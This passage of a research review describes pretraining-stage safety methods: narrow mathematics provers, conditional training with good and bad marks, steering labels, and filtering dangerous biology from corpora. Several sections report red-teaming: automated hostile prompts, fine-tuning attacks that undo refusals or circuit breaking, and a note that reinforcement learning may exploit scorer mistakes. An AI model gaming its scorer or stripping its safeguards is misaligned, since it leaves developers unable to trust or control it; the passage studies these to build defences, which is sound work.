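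From the transfer experiments, one would expect this result when target data is plentiful, though it does not show the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in very small models. The comparison matches model size and geometry data but leaves out the compute for Gemini's earlier training. If that is included, the from-scratch model reached the same score with less compute. But few fields can supply this much data. The 200 billion tokens all cover one branch of school mathematics, yet they are nearly twice the size of Galactica's entire scientific corpus.

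Gemini's earlier training still helped, because the two models suggested somewhat different auxiliary points, and the combined system solved more problems when they shared results. The full AlphaGeometry2 system, with several models and parallel searches, solved 42 of the 50 problems, compared with 27 for the original AlphaGeometry. A developer who trains everything from scratch loses this source of variety, though other differences in training might supply some of it.

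AlphaGeometry2's narrowness also limited it in two ways. Its formal language could express 88 per cent of the Olympiad's geometry problems, but not those involving three-dimensional figures or inequalities, among others. Each problem also had to be translated into that language. Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini for this, and it succeeded on 33 of 44.

They also gave the 50 problems to two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini, and neither solved any. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), other studies from that year found that leading general models were weaker at geometry than at algebra. General models have since become far better at mathematics, so these results are out of date, and a specialised prover has to compete with the newer models.

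### AlphaProof and its general-purpose translator

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, covers a wider range of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it proves theorems in Lean, a formal language widely used to check proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters takes in the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program follows the most promising suggestions, and Lean checks each one.

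Hubert and colleagues gave their network its own pretraining run on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which they considered essential because so few formal proofs were available. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 examples of proof steps from Lean's human-written library. Because the pretraining mix was technical throughout, this is close to the experiment missing from GPT-f, but it is not a controlled test of what general text would have added. The mix also contained human traces.

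AlphaProof gained most of its abilities through reinforcement learning. It tried to prove or disprove millions of statements, and its network learned from every attempt that Lean confirmed. People had formalised far too few interesting statements for this training, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini-based model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. Faulty translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

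AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry2, which handled geometry, it matched a silver medallist's score, but the computation took days, far longer than the contestants had.

AlphaProof's pretraining used little compute, about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6NT estimate, or around half a per cent of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning used much more, at about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The hardest problems needed further training on variants of each problem, which could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem. Pretraining a separate base therefore adds little to the total compute for a prover of this kind.

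### How far a science-only system can compete

The systems built since 2020 suggest that STEM AI's training competitiveness depends at least as much on the supply of data as on the difficulty of scientific problems, the factor Hubinger emphasised. In plane geometry, software can generate as many correct examples as a model can use, and a model trained from scratch matched one that started from a pretrained model. In formal mathematics more broadly, a computer can check the answers but developers still need a source of problems, and AlphaProof used a general model to obtain them. In scientific writing, Galactica ran short of text, and Minerva did better by building on a model trained on general text.

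Most of the benefits Hubinger hoped for from STEM AI lie outside mathematics, in fields where data is harder to get. A laboratory cannot quickly produce 100 million correct experiments, and a simulator is only as reliable as the physics in it. Under the transfer formula, pretraining helps most when measurements are scarce, at least if they resemble something in the pretraining text. A competitor who adapts a general base may therefore get better results in the fields where a science-only system was supposed to be most useful.

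A narrow prover still has some appeal. It is small, its training can avoid most human text, and users can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model that found it, though they must still check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. To keep most knowledge of people out of the prover, a developer could have a general model translate questions into formal statements and pass on only those. But the general model would then choose what the prover works on, and the developer would need a way to check its translations.

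## 2023: Building human preferences into pretraining

STEM AI would make a model safer by leaving text out of its corpus. A developer can also keep the text and change what the model learns from it. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict whatever comes next, so a model that reads insults learns to write them, and a model shown buggy code tends to continue it with more bugs. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looked for a way for a model to learn about bad text without imitating it.

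They doubted that developers could fix the problem afterwards. Earlier studies had found that large models retain their training data even while learning new tasks, and that this effect increases with model size. Deleting all the bad text was also unattractive because it reduces capability and can make a model less robust to such text later.

### Three preferences that software can score

The method needs a score for every sentence in the corpus, so Korbak and colleagues chose three preferences that software could check.

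Detoxify, a classifier with 124 million parameters, scored offensive language by estimating the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, a program searched for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and a small language tool picked out names of people, places and organisations. The score was the number of these items per character. For code, a style checker counted violations per character of PEP 8, the standard Python style guide.

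These are crude stand-ins for what people want. For example, under the second rule, a sentence about Napoleon entering Moscow counts as containing two pieces of personal information. But the scores are consistent and easy to compute, which makes them suitable for comparing training methods.

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and started from random weights. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the optimal amount for that size under the scaling laws of the time. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of varied documents, or from Python files on GitHub. By the 6NT estimate, one run took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 430,000 times less than the larger Olmo 3 model.

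### Five objectives

Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model gives document x. Korbak and colleagues compared it with five objectives that also use the scores.

Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores. In the toxicity experiments, the team kept the best-scoring quarter of the documents and trained on it about four times, so that every model processed the same number of tokens.

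Unlikelihood training maximises the likelihood of tokens in well-scored segments (sentences or lines of code), as in ordinary pretraining. For each token in a badly scored segment, it instead maximises log(1 − π) to lower π, the token's predicted probability.

Reward-weighted regression keeps every segment but weights it by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward (the score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better) and β sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. For toxicity, R runs from 0 for a clean sentence to −1 for a certainly toxic one, and the team used β = 1. A certainly toxic sentence therefore counts 37 per cent as much as a clean one, which may be why this objective changed the model's behaviour so little.

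Advantage-weighted regression gives the network a second output, which predicts the reward. A segment counts more in training if its reward is higher than predicted, and less if it is lower.

The fifth objective, conditional training, puts a mark in front of every segment. The mark is a new token meaning "good" if the reward reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model then trains in the ordinary way on the marked text:

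L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

Here x¹ to xⁿ are the document's segments and c¹ to cⁿ their marks.

### From a scored sentence to generated text

Suppose a document contains these three sentences, with invented toxicity scores. In the toxicity experiment, the threshold was about 0.00056.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The library opens at nine. | 0.0003 | Good |
| The heating is a disaster. | 0.004 | Bad |
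| Whoever runs this place is an idiot. | 0.97 | Bad |

The model reads the document with each mark in front of its sentence, and learns that text after a good mark is bland, while text after a bad mark may be anything else. The second sentence is harmless, but it got a bad mark because the threshold was so strict that only about 5 per cent of sentences got a good one, so a bad mark meant little more than that a sentence was not among the safest.

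When someone uses the model, software places a good mark at the start and the model continues from there:

x ~ π(· | c¹ = good)

Because the marks were part of the training text, the model can produce them itself. It might write a polite sentence, then a bad mark, then an insult. For toxicity and personal information, the team prevented this by setting the probability of both marks to zero during generation. For code, they blocked only the bad mark and deleted the good ones afterwards. They also left about 1 per cent of segments unmarked in training, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely worsened its behaviour.

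Conditional training separates what a model learns from what it writes by default. The model learns from the whole corpus, including insults that are marked as bad, whereas a filtered model is trained on only part of it. The forum version of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* also argues that conditional training may be safer than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest possible score, including through outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes. A conditionally trained model imitates the human text that passed the threshold, and nothing in its training pushes it towards higher scores than that. The post presents this as a hypothesis, and models with 124 million parameters are a poor test of it.

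### Less bad text, with and without an attacker

Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. But the scorers had also guided the training, so the experiment can't detect offensive text that Detoxify, the toxicity scorer, misses.

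The team also measured how far each model's predictions were from GPT-3's, as a rough guide to general ability. Every objective except conditional training was beaten by another on both ability and behaviour in at least one of the three tasks. Filtering produced the cleanest code, but it lost the most ability on both the code and personal information tasks. The two regression methods did poorly throughout.

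The team then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, to see how useful their knowledge was for other tasks. The table gives average scores on eight of the tests.

| Objective | Trained to avoid toxicity | Trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
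| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of ordinary pretraining in both columns and scored slightly higher on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Results were less encouraging on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Training models to prefer tidy code apparently made them somewhat worse at writing code that works, at least in models this small.

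The team had InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, write adversarial prompts, which are openings likely to draw out bad text. In each of ten rounds, the team showed it examples of the prompts that had worked best and had it write 20 more. The team ran this search separately against each model. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training kept the average score up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining did. On toxicity, the most effective prompt the team lists against the ordinary model drew replies with an average score of 0.96, while the most effective one against the conditional model drew replies averaging 0.16.

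The attacks still worked, and their success kept rising through the tenth round. Some prompts also drew worse responses than the averages suggest. When the prompt was a list of email addresses, the conditional model replied with 0.058 items of personal information per character, while the best prompt against the ordinary model drew 0.036. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust objective against toxic prompts but the least robust against requests for personal information, so an objective's success on one preference does not reliably predict its success on another.

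### Switching halfway, or at nine-tenths

A separate pretraining run is justified only if fine-tuning can't do the same job. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50 per cent and 90 per cent of their training and switched them to the objectives that use feedback. The models switched at 50 per cent then trained on about 1.66 billion tokens with feedback, and those switched at 90 per cent on about 330 million. All runs used the same data in the same order.

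Switching to conditional training partway through was less effective than using it from the start. The personal information score was 0.0013 with marks throughout, 0.0018 with marks in the second half and 0.0023 with marks in the last tenth, so the latest switch left about 1.8 times as much personal information in the output as marking throughout. The conditionally pretrained model took ten rounds of attack to reach a score that the fine-tuned model reached after one. The gap was also large on toxicity but smaller on code style.

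The team's explanation, called the Fresh Start Hypothesis, was that it is easier to learn desirable behaviour than to forget undesirable behaviour. On this account, a model that has imitated insults for three billion tokens has to unlearn the habit, while a model that has always seen insults marked as bad never acquires it. The team said they had no strong evidence for this explanation.

The model with marks from the start may have behaved better because it had more feedback, regardless of when that feedback came. This simpler explanation fits the experiment equally well, since that model saw ten times as many marked tokens as the model that switched at 90 per cent. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give one model its marked text early and another the same amount late.

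The late switch had another handicap, because the finished model had not been trained on the two marks. The team had to add them to its vocabulary, and both behaviour and ability got worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. A developer who expects to use such marks could perhaps avoid part of this loss by reserving them and occasionally using them in ordinary pretraining.

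The halfway switch may be the more useful result for a developer planning a budget. In the invented example of a base model that costs 100 units, branching at 50 per cent costs 50 units and branching at 90 per cent costs 10. The earlier branch recovered more of the benefit, but it is not a cheap variant.

### Fixing preferences before the run

In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that the method looked expensive because fine-tuning a model is much easier than tagging a whole corpus and training from scratch. The authors replied that a small, efficient scorer would need only a fraction of pretraining's compute, and that developers could reuse the labels in later runs.

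The arithmetic mostly supports them on labelling. Reading a token takes a third as much compute per parameter as training on it, so labelling with an n-parameter scorer increases the compute of a run by a fraction n/(3N) when an N-parameter model reads each token once. In the toxicity experiment, the scorer was as large as the model, and labelling added about a third. For a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, the same scorer would add almost nothing. Another commenter guessed that labelling with a previous-generation model would add 10 per cent, which corresponds to a scorer about 30 per cent as large as the new model.

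Reusable labels don't help a developer who changes their mind about what the labels should measure. Suppose the developer of the personal-information model decides after the run that names of public figures are acceptable. They have to score the corpus again, and the finished weights still reflect the old rule. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this pre-committing: a developer who picks a few signals by hand and later needs another must restart the whole training pipeline. In the running example, the developer must use another 100 units or wait for the next base model.

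The commenter who raised the cost also suggested that a developer could reduce the risk by first trying out preferences through fine-tuning existing models, testing them thoroughly, and using pretraining only for the settled version. The method then requires changing the planned pretraining run but not adding a second.

Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked well in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which gives this plan some support. A prototype would quickly reveal a scorer that penalises every mention of Napoleon, but it would be less likely to reveal a loss of ability that builds up over trillions of tokens. The plan therefore suits simple preferences that are unlikely to change, such as not printing card numbers, better than contested ones, such as how to discuss politics. Developers can leave the contested ones to post-training, where a correction takes 5 units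 instead of 100.

Conditional training also suits a shared base model better than filtering does. If one of a developer's five products is a moderation tool that has to recognise abuse, it can use what the model learned from text marked as bad. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which trains finished models further for safety and other qualities, similarly suggests that fine-grained control is probably better than removing capabilities.

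The drawback is that the model can still produce the bad behaviour. Korbak and colleagues confirmed that it tended to write toxic text when it started from the bad mark. A commenter on *How to control an LLM's behavior*, a forum post from later in 2023 that builds on the method, worried that a bug or leaked weights could let someone call up a thoroughly misaligned system. A commenter on the original post proposed deleting the bad mark from the vocabulary before release, which would make this harder. But anyone who has the weights can train a replacement, so conditional training offers little protection against someone who wants the bad behaviour.

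### What tiny models can support

When asked, the authors said they weren't sure whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. They thought the steady improvement with more data was weak evidence that results would also improve with model size.

The comparison with fine-tuning has probably aged worse than the rest. Korbak and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning because their attempts at reinforcement learning did not produce competitive results. They never built an assistant, and they expected that building one would take less data with reinforcement learning from human feedback than with their method. They hoped better pretraining would reduce how much of that reinforcement learning was needed. Developers now do much more post-training, which may erase a gap measured between two small models that had no such training.

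On the other hand, the experiment used more data for fine-tuning than was usual. The shorter fine-tuning run used 10 per cent of the token budget, while published runs of the time used between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent. Heavy post-training has also not made models fully robust to hostile prompts, so the original question remains open.

### Control tokens in larger models

Google took up the idea within months in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. Korbak and colleagues cite the PaLM 2 technical report for good results on toxicity from adding control tokens, such as their own good and bad marks, to only a fraction of the pretraining data. If a fraction is enough, labelling costs less, and most of the corpus stays free of preferences the developer might regret.

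*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), published the same month, described a version from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets and models. Despite the title, the project started from existing models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters and trained them further on documents that began with descriptive tags and a short synopsis. The two smaller models each read about 4 billion tokens. Rallio used readable tags so that auditors and users could see which values had gone into the training data. The evidence that the tags controlled behaviour was a toy example in which one set of tags produced a helpful chatbot and another produced a very unhelpful one.

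*MOSAIC* (2026) changes even less. It keeps the finished model frozen and, for each category of safety rule, trains fewer than ten control tokens, which operators insert into the input when they want the rule to apply. Adding a rule means training a few new vectors instead of repeating pretraining. But the tokens can interfere with one another when operators combine them, and they can make the model refuse harmless requests. The base model is also pretrained in the usual way, so this approach doesn't prevent it from learning undesirable behavior in the first place, as Korbak and colleagues wanted to do.

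Other work combines marks with additional methods. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) flags harmful passages with a warning token and also uses rewritten text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) finds that the best time to start safety interventions depends on how the finished model generates text.

Castillo and colleagues tested conditional pretraining at a larger scale, in models with about 400 million and 3 billion parameters. They replaced the two marks with hundreds of labels for what a passage is about and how it is written. They made the labels by running the corpus through an existing 4-billion-parameter model and using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable features. After filtering and grouping, the 3-billion-parameter model had 844 labels, and each stretch of text came with some labels that applied to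 it and some that did not.

The labels also enter the network by a separate route. Castillo and colleagues explain why with a small formula. If f is the kind of text that the model is writing, an ordinary model predicts the next token as

p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) × p(f | context)

The last factor is the model's estimate of what kind of text this is, and whoever writes the context can change it. A few sentences in the style of a rude forum may be enough to make rudeness likely. A model that receives f as an input predicts p(next | context, f), so it doesn't have to infer f from the context. Korbak's marks already work this way, but they are in the same stream as the user's text. In the new design, a separate encoder reads the labels, and the text can't alter them.

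The team then asked each model to express a given concept in its answers while an attacker added text to make it stop. For comparison, they fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an older open model of similar size, on the same steered conversations. One version followed a written instruction and the other followed a list of labels.

| Model and method | Concept score kept after a search for hostile prompts, % | Concepts removed by a trained attacker |
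|---|---|---|
| 3-billion model, labels in pretraining | 92 | 2 of 37 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow an instruction | 85 | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow labels | 73 | 11 of 33 |

Without an attacker, the instruction-following version of Pythia expressed the concepts more strongly than the new model. The benefit of pretraining was robustness, as in the 2023 experiments. Two newer open models that received the concept only in their prompts kept, in the first attack, 26 and 19 per cent of their scores.

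Pythia differs from the new model in its data and design, so the better-controlled comparison is at the smaller scale, where Castillo and colleagues trained an ordinary model of matching size with the same data and recipe. After the attacks, the conditional model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, and the best ordinary alternative scored no more than 0.83. The two still differ in both their labels and the separate encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. An attacker who can write directly into the network's internals also removes most of the steering.

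These experiments test whether a model keeps expressing a chosen concept, not whether it avoids toxic text or protects personal information, so they don't replicate the 2023 result. But they make it more plausible that, in models about 25 times larger than Korbak's, labels in pretraining give a kind of control that fine-tuning struggles to match.

The drawbacks were larger too. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most benchmarks, scoring 35.0 per cent against 38.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeated data, because they trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times to save on labelling. Labelling took 5 to 10 per cent of their compute, and they estimate it would take about 50 per cent for a corpus that the model reads only once. The n/(3N) rule gives 44 per cent for these model sizes, but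 only about 4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model with the same labeller.

They also use a broad set of labels to avoid committing to values before the run. The developer first chooses a vocabulary rich enough to describe most values, then decides after the run which labels to turn up or down. A preference that the vocabulary can't express would still need another run. Translating a new preference into labels is also imprecise. Castillo and colleagues built a tool that does this from a one-sentence description, and on new concepts its output had a similarity of 0.41 to labels fitted from examples, where 1 would be a perfect match.

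## 2025–2026: Removing dangerous subjects from the corpus

Conditional training keeps bad text in the corpus. That may be acceptable for toxic language, since anyone can write an insult without help, but it is much less acceptable for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the corpus follows the same idea as STEM AI but removes much less. The model can still learn about people, history and most of science, and misses only a dangerous part of biology.

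Developers can withhold knowledge more cheaply by training a finished model to refuse certain questions, or by using unlearning to suppress a capability it already has. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in its article on *Deep Ignorance* that such suppression is plausible only when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and in earlier studies further training consistently undid such safeguards within several hundred steps.

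### A word list and a classifier

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models from scratch to test whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model lasts longer than suppressing it after the model has learned it. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about dual-use biology. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which gave the team examples of what to remove.

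The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from the papers, and the team kept the 6,178 that were common enough there relative to general biology papers. Software searches every document for these terms. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the corpus without further checks.

The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on almost 200,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge. Most of the expert-labelled examples were journal papers, so the classifier might have missed the same facts in a lecture or an exam. To reduce this risk, the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the classifier's training data. They also set a low threshold, rejecting any document with an estimated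 probability of about 1 per cent or more.

The team compared a strong and a weak version of the filter.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed, % | Midtraining documents removed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: word list only | 8.42 | 9.36 |
| Weak: word list in pretraining, both stages in midtraining | 8.42 | 4.96 |

The strong filter removes every document with two listed terms, without running the classifier. With the weak filter, the classifier checks those documents and, in midtraining, keeps almost half of them.

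All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. To keep the totals equal, the team repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models. The team also replaced removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the training data similar.

### Biology scores and general ability

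Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when given only the answer options. They also used a completion test, which presents each option separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

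| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice, % | Dangerous biology, completion, % | Average of four general tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

On the completion test, both filtered models scored close to random guessing. On multiple choice, they scored about halfway between guessing and the unfiltered model. They may have used shortcuts that the team didn't catch, or learned something from documents that passed the filter. Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the lower scores. When the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice documents, both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed the same.

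The weak filter's apparent improvement in general ability comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test, where the score rose from 47 to 54. The other three tests average 59.0 for the unfiltered model and 59.2 for the weakly filtered one, so filtering probably made no measurable difference on these general tests.

But the filtering also removed useful science. In random samples of what the weak filter had removed from the midtraining data, the team found abstracts on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, and an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics. Other removed documents had nothing to do with biology, including an article about oil prices during the pandemic and a description of a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

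A looser version of the filter gives a rough idea of how much the word list over-removes. It used both stages throughout and rejected a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain unwanted knowledge. This removed 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list alone removed. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, and describes the false-positive rate as probably high. Over-removal does little harm to a general model with 6.9 billion parameters, but it could matter a good deal to a medical company that wants to build on the same base model.

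### Resistance to further training

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. The longest of these fine-tuning attacks ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, while the longest the team found in comparable earlier work ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the original unfiltered model.

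For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles the network's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Before any tampering, this worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly lost its effect when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

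The attack was long by the standards of the field but took little compute. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the number used to train the model, so anyone who can run the first hundred steps can probably run many more. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP Benchmark reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably need even scarcer expertise. Filtering therefore protects best against people who can train a model but don't have the right text, and much less against a state laboratory with its own specialists.

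The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This slightly slowed relearning as measured by the multiple-choice test, but it did not help against the other attacks and sometimes raised the filtered models' biology scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language and so better able to exploit the multiple-choice format.

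### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was included with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

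A chatbot that only repeats what a paper says adds little for someone who already has the paper, but a model that can search for documents, combine them, plan the work and correct the user's mistakes probably adds more. If the model is open-weight, the same person can both fine-tune it and give it a search tool, so the relevant attack combines the two.

A more capable model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology it did learn. Preventing that would mean removing much more science or weakening the model's general reasoning, either of which would make the model much less useful to its developer. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak to show how serious this problem is. A developer that keeps the weights private can at least monitor the model for such reasoning. Rathi and Radford point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*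 (2026) that a model without this knowledge would have to work through the subject step by step, which gives monitoring software more text in which to detect the reasoning.

### Compute and machine time

*Deep Ignorance* reports that the most compute-intensive version of its filtering, which applied both stages to the whole corpus, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used for a training run. About 70 per cent of the filtering compute went into building the classifier, mostly to have larger language models label and rewrite documents. Running the finished classifier took most of the rest.

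The training figure is higher than the 6NT estimate because the team repeated some calculations to save memory, which raised the total to about 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token. With the usual 6, filtering would still take only about 1.2 per cent of training compute.

Filtering looks much more demanding relative to training when measured in machine time. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The paper's estimate for one training run is about 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering took 18 per cent as much machine time as training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20,000 GPU-hours for a run of the same size, which would make the figure 14 per cent.

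The FLOP figure excludes work done on CPUs, including the search for 6,178 terms in roughly 500 million documents. GPU-hours include all the time a GPU is reserved, even when it is idle. If the classifier alone had used all 2,880 hours, each GPU would have run at just over 1 per cent of the speed the team measured in training. The GPUs probably spent most of the time waiting for the word search or processing documents inefficiently. A developer could avoid some of this waste by running the search on cheaper machines first.

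The share falls as models get larger, as it does with labelling for conditional training. It would drop from 18 per cent to about 4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same text with equal efficiency.

Filtering also takes less work the second time. Developers can train any number of models on one filtered corpus, and removing the same subject from a new corpus needs only another pass through the existing word list and classifier. Removing a different subject, such as methods of cyberattack, requires new terms, new labelled examples and a new classifier. Neither measure includes the expert work behind those examples. WMDP cost $200,000 to make. That sum covered more subjects than biology, but it is large next to the $476,000 compute contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*.

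The filter's cost therefore matters much less than whether the developer applies it to a planned run or has to pay for a second run.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons data

Anthropic tested a broader filter in the same month that the first version of *Deep Ignorance* appeared. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents.

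The researchers spent much of the project looking for a good classifier. They compared several methods, including fine-tuning a small model on labelled examples, giving a large model written instructions, counting dangerous names, and training a simple classifier on words and word pairs. They also compared how well two models predicted a document, one of them specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicted the document much better, the document was probably harmful.

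Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they tested their filters on synthetic documents. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, worked best, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. The small fine-tuned model did almost as well. They then combined the two, using the large model to check what the small one flagged. Surprisingly, a model trained on data filtered this way had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the synthetic documents were too different from real pretraining data for a high score on them to reliably predict how well a filter would work.

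They chose the small model on its own. At one threshold, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because guessing already gives 25 per cent:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little dangerous knowledge to remove. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the knowledge measured by multiple-choice questions, but the two projects used different questions, models and thresholds. Anthropic's result mainly shows that a more cautious filter can remove some of the dangerous knowledge without visible damage to other abilities. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore that knowledge.

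They also compared different thresholds and found that when the filter was too aggressive, the loss was mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance* found the same problem in its removed documents. It arises partly because the filter makes a single decision about each document. A long article on public health may contain one dangerous paragraph, and the filter has to either keep that paragraph or remove the whole article.

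### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to solve this by filtering tokens instead of documents. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, which learned some French from French phrases in English web pages. If a model can learn from such short passages, a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them all.

Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget set, the knowledge to remove. The retain set, the knowledge to keep, included biology, which is close enough to medicine that careless filtering could damage it. They tested two ways of removing medical tokens.

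In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but gets no training signal for predicting it. If m_t is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, training minimises

L = −Σ_t (1 − m_t) × log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

If medical words are left in the text, it stays coherent, but the model can still learn something about them from their context. Removal replaces each medical token with a special placeholder, so the model never sees the word, but this leaves gaps in the sentences. In "the nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the model might see only "the nurse", a row of placeholders and "before lunch".

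To decide which tokens were medical, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder on an existing 9-billion-parameter model and selected 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They also included neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label could cover a whole phrase. Running this over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample this way and trained a classifier on it that needs much less.

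That classifier reads text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing depending on what follows. Its base model has 224 million parameters. By the n/(3N) rule, labelling the corpus for a model with 1.8 billion parameters would add about 4 per cent to that model's training compute, or about 8 per cent if the 224 million counts only one of the two directions.

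The team trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In one set of tests on 521-million-parameter models, they removed between 3 and 50 per cent of tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering.

They then measured how far filtering set each model back. For a filtered model trained with compute C, they took its loss on medical text and estimated the compute C₀ with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss:

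slowdown = C / C₀

In the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of around 30-fold, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers, whose models are far larger than these.

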